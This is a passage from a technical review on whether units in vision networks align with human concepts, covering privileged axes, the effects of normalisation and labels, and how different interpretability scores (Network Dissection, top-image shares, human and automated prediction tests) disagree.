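The scores and the cross-entropy loss stay the same. Wang and colleagues note that cross-entropy is a special case of InfoNCE in which each image is paired with the weight vector of its class.

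In another experiment, contrastive networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with two images of the same class as each matching pair, so the labels were part of the training. In the non-negative network, most of the activity was in ten coordinates, the same number as the classes. In the ordinary network, no small group of coordinates stood out, so labels alone weren't enough to concentrate the activity in one coordinate per class.

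Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) likewise point out in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* that cross-entropy doesn't determine how a network distributes activity over its coordinates. They assign each class a separate block of coordinates and penalise activity outside it. With 512 coordinates and 100 classes, each class would get five. This made the coordinates sparser and more consistent by class than ordinary cross-entropy did, without reducing accuracy. The penalty would have improved little if labels alone had already aligned the layer closely with the classes.

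For self-supervised networks, the symmetry argument applies to the embedding that enters the loss rather than to the encoder's output $h$. But SimCLR's head begins with a linear map $W$, which can undo a rotation $R$ of $h$, since $(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh$. The loss therefore doesn't favour any particular axes in $h$ either.

Minimising the Barlow Twins loss does not favour individual units, even though the loss compares individual coordinates. The loss is lowest when the correlation matrix $C$ between the two views is the identity matrix $I$. Applying the same rotation $R$ to the embeddings of both views then gives $RCR^\top = RR^\top = I$, so the rotated embeddings also minimise the loss.

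Rotation can change the Barlow Twins loss before training reaches that point, but the change does not favour concepts. Suppose that two uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1, and that their correlations across the two views are 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is $0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both correlations are 0.7, and the correlations between different coordinates have magnitude 0.2. The loss becomes $0.18 + 0.08\lambda$, which is lower for any $\lambda$ below 1. In this example, the loss favours spreading agreement between the views evenly over the coordinates. This preference probably does not explain the selective units that Prince and colleagues found in a Barlow Twins network, especially since those units are further from the loss than these coordinates.

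### Where preferred axes can come from

If the loss doesn't fix the axes of the inner layers, something else that treats units separately must do so. The nonlinearity is the most obvious candidate. Suppose a layer computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. To learn the rotated layer $Ru$ instead, the network would need weights $W'$ for which

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W'x) = R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

for every input. The left side is never negative, but most rotations would make some values on the right negative. In general, only a reordering of the units works. Without the ReLU, $W' = RW$ would work for every rotation.

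This could explain the axis-aligned detectors in the Places classifier without relying on its labels, because AlexNet applies a ReLU to conv5. It also limits what the symmetry argument implies for convolutional encoders, because a standard ResNet ends with a ReLU followed by an average over positions, so the 2,048 units of $h$ in SimCLR or MoCo v2 are already non-negative. This fits the results of Dai and colleagues, who found more detectors in MoCo v2 than in a classifier of the same design.

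A preferred axis doesn't have to match a concept. For example, a ReLU makes units different from other directions in activation space, but a unit can still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment on networks whose activation functions single out directions other than the individual units. After training, activations clustered around those directions and not around the units. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks, because the experiment directly changed the suspected cause, the nonlinearity. But it measured where activations cluster, not whether the directions match concepts.

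In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether certain axes also help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an added loss to make one layer's axes either similar to or different from those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks with similar axes were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The researchers see this as support for the idea that nonlinearities make some axes better than others.

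Srivastava and colleagues' measure of alignment also depends on the layer as a whole, so their result could instead have arisen because the additional loss transferred useful information from the reference network or pushed the other networks away from it. They don't report varying the nonlinearity, and all of their networks were trained with labels.

Dropout also treats units separately, because it sets randomly chosen ones to zero during training. Bau and colleagues removed it from the layers after conv5 in the Places205 AlexNet. This indirectly changed conv5, which had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Accuracy fell only from 50.0 to 49.2 per cent.

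The optimiser could also favour individual units. Plain gradient descent treats a rotated set of weights the same way as the original. Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so its path through training depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a useful test of these ideas because it acts on each channel separately. It subtracts the channel's mean over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. When Bau and colleagues added it to the Places205 AlexNet, the number of detectors fell considerably, although accuracy rose slightly to 50.5 per cent. They suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

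Full whitening would make the channels uncorrelated and equal in variance, and they would stay that way after any rotation. Batch normalisation only equalises the variances. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have standard deviations of 3 and 1, normalising them leaves them uncorrelated. Rotating them by 45 degrees before normalising gives them a correlation of magnitude 0.8. So batch normalisation depends on the axes, and doesn't by itself leave the network free to rotate them.

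A weaker version of the explanation could still be right, because differences in scale between channels might help to keep the axes from rotating. Another possibility is that normalised units respond to more kinds of input. If a channel's values are symmetric around zero after normalisation, the ReLU passes about half of them unless the learned offset changes this. Bau and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

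Batch normalisation doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors. ResNet uses it throughout, yet had the most unique detectors of the four designs compared, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. However, ResNet is also much deeper and has more units in its last layer. In a separate experiment on AlexNet, widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replacing the later layers with an average produced many more detectors at similar accuracy. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

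ResNet's high detector count doesn't contradict the AlexNet result, because ResNet might have even more detectors without batch normalisation. Comparisons between training objectives should use networks with the same normalisation. Dai and colleagues' two ResNet-50s had the same normalisation, but Prince and colleagues' two AlexNets didn't.

### Output coordinates and hidden units in transformers

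In a transformer, the coordinates of a block's output have much less reason to be special than the hidden units of its MLP. Leaving out normalisation, the MLP part of a block computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity that acts on each hidden unit separately. Suppose we replace $x$ with $Rx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$. The hidden units keep exactly the same values, and the output is simply $Rx_{\text{new}}$. The attention part also reads and writes through linear maps, so the whole transformer can work with rotated output coordinates.

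Layer normalisation, which transformers apply to each token, restricts this freedom only slightly. It divides the token by a measure of its size, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number that the next linear map can absorb. The design therefore gives hidden units preferred axes but output coordinates almost none. Any strong preference in the output coordinates would have to come from training, perhaps from the Adam optimiser.

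Dorszewski et al. and Nalagatla et al. both tested output coordinates. A high score for a coordinate is evidence of axis alignment only if randomly rotated coordinates score lower. If a layer with 768 coordinates clearly separates a concept from everything else, some random directions will also track that concept fairly well.

This could also affect the comparison between DINOv2 and the supervised transformer, in which only the supervised model had coordinates that passed the threshold for "dog". If training with labels moves dogs further from other pictures, more directions will pass the threshold, whether or not they are units. Counting the coordinates that pass before and after a rotation, in both models, would show whether labels improve alignment with units or only separation.

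### Axes that recur across networks

If a network's axes were arbitrary, we would not expect independently trained networks to develop similar ones. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across convolutional networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between these networks and the brain. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), Khosla and co-authors have since reported that the original axes of vision networks match across systems better than randomly rotated ones.

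Comparing axes between networks is the closest available substitute for a rotation test on self-supervised networks. The 2025 conference abstract doesn't name the learning objectives or give separate results for networks trained without labels, so we can't tell whether those networks' axes are as consistent as those of classifiers. Agreement between networks also doesn't establish a match with human concepts, because two networks may share an axis that people can't name.

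The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* cites work on "Rosetta neurons", individual units that recur in models with different designs, tasks and kinds of training. It also cites a comparison of supervised and self-supervised networks in which the intermediate layers were very similar but the final layers diverged, emphasising class structure in the supervised networks and invariance to the alterations used in training in the self-supervised ones. Any effect of labels on individual units should therefore be easiest to find near the end of the network.

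The original axes may still not be the best ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports that in language models, individual axes carry information that rotation would hide, but some rotations align better than the original axes. If vision networks are similar, other axes could match more concepts than the units do, even with an 80 per cent loss under random rotation.

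## Whether the answer depends on how alignment is scored

A network can seem to have many concept-aligned units by one score and few by another, even if its axes aren't arbitrary. Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit's activation map outlines a concept. Goh and colleagues asked whether the images that most activate a unit share a recognisable theme. Prince and colleagues asked whether a unit responds more strongly, on average, to one category than to others. Other researchers have asked whether people can predict a unit's response to new images after seeing examples of its behaviour.

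### An invented unit under each score

Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs' muzzles seen from the front, and weakly to other dark, round things such as buttons and camera lenses. A researcher tests it on 10,000 photographs, 500 of which show a dog.

| Response of the unit | Photographs with a dog | Photographs without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (10) | 57 | 3 |
| Weak (4) | 243 | 1,897 |
| None (0) | 200 | 7,600 |

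Of the 60 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, 57 show dogs, so most people would call it a dog unit. Its average response is 3.1 for dogs and 0.8 for everything else. In a localizer with 288 photographs in each group, this difference is highly significant, with a $t$ of about 11.

The unit does much worse at separating dogs from other things. With a threshold just below 4, it finds 300 of the 500 dogs, but 1,900 of the 2,200 photographs above the threshold have no dog. If the threshold is just below 10, only three photographs without a dog score above it, but the unit misses 443 dogs.

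The IoU depends on how much of each photograph the unit's response and the concept cover. Suppose a strong response covers 5 per cent of a photograph and a weak one 2.2 per cent, and that together these regions make up 0.5 per cent of the total area of all the photographs, the size of the mask in Network Dissection. If dogs fill half of each dog photograph, and the unit's responses in those photographs all fall on the dog's muzzle, the IoU for "dog" is only 0.028. If the list of concepts also includes "muzzle", and muzzles fill 5 per cent of each dog photograph, the same mask has an IoU of 0.12 for "muzzle".

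Finally, a person looks at nine of the photographs that activate the unit most, decides that it detects dogs, and has to pick which of two new photographs activates it more. The first activates the unit strongly, and the second shows no dog and doesn't activate it. The person picks correctly whenever the first photograph shows a dog and guesses when it doesn't, which gives a score of about 98 per cent. If the first photograph activates the unit only weakly, it shows a dog in 11 per cent of cases, and the score drops to 56 per cent.

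| Test | Result | Standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest photographs with a dog | 95% | Above 75% | Pass |
| Higher average response to dogs | $t$ of about 11 | Statistical significance | Pass |
| Overlap with outlined dogs | 0.028 | Above 0.04 | Fail |
| Overlap with outlined muzzles | 0.12 | Above 0.04 | Pass |
| Separating dogs from the rest with one threshold | 60% of dogs found, 86% of selected photographs wrong | More hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms | Fail |
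| A person's predictions for strong responses | 98% | 50% is chance | Pass |
| A person's predictions for weak responses | 56% | 50% is chance | Barely above chance |

### Hit rates and false alarms in real units

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found similar conflicts in a real network, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels. They recorded how 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly.

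One of their measures was the largest share of a unit's 60 most activating photographs that came from a single class. They adapted it from a 2015 study led by Zhou, which called a unit an object detector if people gave the same label to more than 75 per cent of its top images. Another measure compares averages:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's average response to class $A$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average response to all other photographs. A unit can score highly on both measures and still not respond to most of the class. Suppose its response is 10 for a tenth of the photographs in a class and for one in 200 of the others, and zero for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the second measure is 0.90, although the unit doesn't respond to 90 per cent of the class. In fc7, the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units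 scored above 0.9 on the second measure, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on the top-60 measure.

Unit 1199 in fc6 scores highly as a detector for Monarch butterflies, with 0.98 for its top 60 photographs, 59 of which show Monarchs, and 0.92 for the difference in averages. But those 59 are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the unit doesn't respond at all to 72 of the other Monarch photographs.

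Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold for each unit that gave the largest difference between the share of the class above it and the share of other photographs above it. For unit 1199 this difference was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Yet they report that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above the threshold did not show a Monarch, and that for every unit they tested, at least 96 per cent of the photographs above the threshold were from outside the unit's class. They conclude that the hidden layers contain no object detectors.

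These false-alarm figures depend heavily on how rare each class is. Monarchs make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. If 95 per cent of Monarchs and 5 per cent of other photographs exceeded a threshold, the selection would contain fewer than 1,200 Monarchs and about 36,000 other photographs, so 97 per cent of it would be false alarms. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, only 5 per cent of the selection would be false alarms.

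The low hit rates are harder to explain away. Even the best unit by this test, also a Monarch unit, responded to only 8 per cent of Monarch photographs more strongly than to any photograph from another class.

Scoring units against single ImageNet classes also gives a low score to any unit that matches a broader concept. A perfect dog detector would respond to all 118 breeds, so its top 60 photographs might include only one or two of any breed. People who looked at synthetic images made to activate unit 183 in conv5 described them as dogs. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor". The study is therefore better evidence that hidden units don't match classes than that they don't match concepts.

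The researchers also retested the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three larger networks. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, none of the unit's top 60 photographs came from ImageNet's bus classes. In two networks trained on Places365, 27 and 53 per cent did. On average, all three units still responded three to ten times as strongly to buses as to other photographs. The labels may partly explain the low shares, since a photograph from another class, such as "traffic light", can also contain a bus.

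### Naming units from synthetic images

Gale and colleagues also tested how well people can name a unit by showing volunteers synthetic images made to activate it and asking whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units. Bau and colleagues' raters had been able to describe a meaning for 76 per cent of units in the same layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes.

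Most of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the questions people were asked. Bau and colleagues' raters saw patches of real photographs and could describe colours and textures. Gale and colleagues used synthetic images and told volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

Agreement on a unit's name doesn't guarantee that the name fits the unit's behaviour. Volunteers agreed that the synthetic images for some conv5 units showed an object, but the name they gave matched the class of the most activating photograph for only 34 per cent of those units. For output units, whose meaning is known, the figure was 95 per cent. The conv5 figure is based on about 11 units, so it is very uncertain. It may also be too low, because a name can describe an object in the photograph other than the one in its class label.

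### The dispute over the 0.04 threshold

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues didn't explain it. He is right that it needs a justification, since a unit can pass with more than half of its mask outside the concept. He also finds it unimpressive that even their best example units have an IoU of only about 0.3, but he overlooks how the size of the mask limits the score. A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the area can't score above 0.3 for any concept that covers more than about 1.7 per cent.

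Freiesleben argues that overlap isn't enough to show that a unit represents a concept, because removing the unit must also take away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He cites follow-up work in which removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case, and considers this weak support.

Removing a single unit is a hard test for a unit with near-duplicates, and Freiesleben himself notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane". The losses were much larger when Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units.

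Zhou and colleagues originally defended the threshold by saying that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. This doesn't justify calling a unit with an IoU of 0.05 a detector, but the stable order matters more for the question of labels, because that question is about which networks have more aligned units.

The order could change for other networks, however. If one network has ten units with an IoU of 0.20 and another has thirty with an IoU of 0.05, the second has more detectors at a threshold of 0.04 but fewer at 0.10. The threshold does seem to matter with CLIP-Dissect, because a single fixed threshold would have made DINOv2 stand out instead of the supervised transformer. Dai and colleagues' comparison of unique detectors may also be sensitive to the threshold, since the number of unique detectors showed no clear trend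 with the share of labels.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a test that requires neither an IoU threshold nor a list of concepts. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose which one activates it strongly. A unit's score is the share of correct answers.

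The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each of nine models, and about 30 people judged each unit. Six of the models were ordinary ImageNet classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B transformer. The seventh was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, and the last two were CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 and one with a ViT-B. In the transformers, they tested units from the MLPs.

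All nine models scored about 80 per cent with real photographs as examples. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the right photograph, they recognised it in about 60 per cent of trials. Scores were lower with synthetic examples. Before the main study, the researchers decided that a difference of less than ten percentage points would not be practically relevant, and they found no practically relevant difference between the models.

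Whether a model learned from class labels or captions makes little difference to this score. None of the models learned from images alone, so the experiment can't show whether such models would score similarly.

Scores also vary between layers, which the averages don't show. In both CLIP models, scores had a strong positive correlation with depth, but the correlation was much weaker in a ResNet and a ViT trained on ImageNet. CLIP's late layers may therefore be easier to interpret than its average suggests, and its early layers harder. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that CLIP's larger training set explains the stronger correlation, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the set's size from the effect of training on captions.

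The scores depend heavily on how strongly the photographs activate the unit. For the ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's responses. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people shown synthetic examples scored close to chance. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs weren't always easy to predict with less extreme ones. As with CLIP's East Africa unit, a person can understand a unit's strongest responses without understanding most of what it does.

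A high score also doesn't require a unit to match only one concept. If the nine examples include both dogs and lamps, a person can recognise either one in a new photograph. People can also recognise a pattern they have no word for. An 80 per cent score is therefore possible even if a large share of units are polysemantic or unnameable.

### An automated version for 835 models

Human experiments are too expensive to cover every unit, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Instead of asking a person, they used DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The probability of a correct choice is

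$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the two new photographs, and $s$ is a photograph's average similarity to a set of examples. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted the constant $\alpha$ to human scores. For example, if the four similarities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, in the order of the formula, the bracket equals 0.40. With $\alpha = 5$, $p$ would be 0.88. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

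The automated score correlated with human scores at 0.80 for individual units, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimate is the maximum possible given the noise in the human scores. They also used it to pick the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and people found the same units easy or hard. DreamSim uses models with CLIP-style training, which could bias the score towards CLIP's units. But two other similarity measures, based on ImageNet classifiers, agreed equally well with the human ranking of the nine original models, so any bias is probably small at the level of whole models.

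The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, leaving out the first and last layers and units whose output never changes. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The models differed mostly in their least interpretable units, while the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. Scoring only the best units might therefore show little difference between models whose averages differ.

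This study can't settle whether labels matter either, because all the models had at least some fine-tuning on ImageNet, according to Zimmermann and colleagues. Some started as masked autoencoders or CLIP encoders, but they don't report results by type of training. Among models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, a small EVA-02 transformer pretrained by predicting masked parts of images scored 0.890, and a ViT-B/8 pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels scored 0.871. The two models also differ in size and patch width, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of labels.

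Training with captions did not consistently raise or lower the rankings of the nine original models. CLIP's ResNet-50 ranked above the ordinary ResNet-50, but CLIP's ViT-B/32 ranked below the ordinary ViT-B/32.

Results from the automated score also seem to contradict an earlier finding. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to have more useful features, but Zimmermann and colleagues found a negative correlation, of about −0.5, between a model's average automated score and its ImageNet accuracy. During training, a ResNet-50's automated score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through ImageNet and then declined as accuracy rose, while the number of unique detectors in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier rose as training went on.

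These results are compatible, because a unit can be easy to predict without adding a new concept. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A hundred units that detect plain green would raise the average predictability of a layer but add only one unique detector. The average score was above chance even before training, when the units mostly depended on colour.

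The two approaches give more similar results on how scores change with depth. Across the 835 models, the average score started high, dipped in the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and then fell in the last tenth. In the scene-trained AlexNet, human raters could interpret 59 per cent of the units in the first convolutional layer, 49 per cent in the second, 64 per cent in the third, 67 per cent in the fourth and 76 per cent in the fifth.

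### Concept lists that resemble the training labels

Any score that compares units with a fixed list of concepts favours networks whose units match that list. Most of Broden's concepts are scenes and objects, which suits networks trained to classify scenes or objects. The groups of ImageNet classes that Nalagatla and colleagues use favour the supervised model in the same way.

A concept list can't be expected to include patterns that people have no word for, but it may also omit concepts that people can name. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden lacks.

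Self-supervised networks could have many units that match concepts people can easily name but that fit none of Broden's categories. A network trained to predict how far a picture has been rotated needs to represent "upside down", and one trained on video might represent "moving left". CLIP's units for views from above or for many copies of an object would also fall outside Broden's categories. A test limited to orientations and camera positions might reverse the bias and favour a rotation network over an ImageNet classifier.

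CLIP-Dissect reduces the problem of a limited concept list by choosing from 20,000 words, though it can't assign a phrase such as "seen from above" unless someone adds it. The human prediction test needs no list, but a unit can also pass it by responding to something that has no name. With open descriptions, such as those Hernandez and colleagues collected for DINO, people can use any name, and researchers can still check whether different people choose the same one.

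The list's bias probably affects the comparison between ImageNet labels and pretext tasks more than the comparison between MoCo v2 and a classifier, because MoCo v2 matched or beat the classifier on Broden despite any disadvantage. A broader list would be more likely to increase MoCo v2's lead than to remove it.

### Disagreements that remain

The 2017 pretext-task networks had few object detectors under Network Dissection, while Prince and colleagues' Barlow Twins network had many selective units under a localizer. A localizer is easier to pass, which explains part of the difference. The training methods and layers also differed, and may have contributed.

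Both studies used Network Dissection, so the difference between those pretext-task networks and MoCo v2 must come from the training, the network design or both, not from the score. MoCo v2's result therefore counts against the claim that a network needs labels to develop many concept detectors.

DINOv2 had fewer detected concepts in its final block than a supervised transformer, while MoCo v2 compared well with a supervised ResNet-50. The reason for these opposite results is less clear, because the studies by Nalagatla and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues used different scores, concept lists, network designs and types of unit, any of which could explain them.

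Researchers also disagree about how much sparse autoencoders improve on raw units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated the autoencoders' features as more interpretable than raw units in every layer. Using their automated score, Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong benefit in one GoogLeNet layer, where the raw units already averaged 0.912. In a less interpretable ResNet-50 layer, features scored up to 0.922, compared with 0.854 for the raw units. Both kinds of score depend on the images with the strongest responses, so the choice of score probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. The features may have a larger advantage where raw units are harder to interpret. A transformer's output coordinates are likely to be hard to interpret because they have little reason to line up with concepts.
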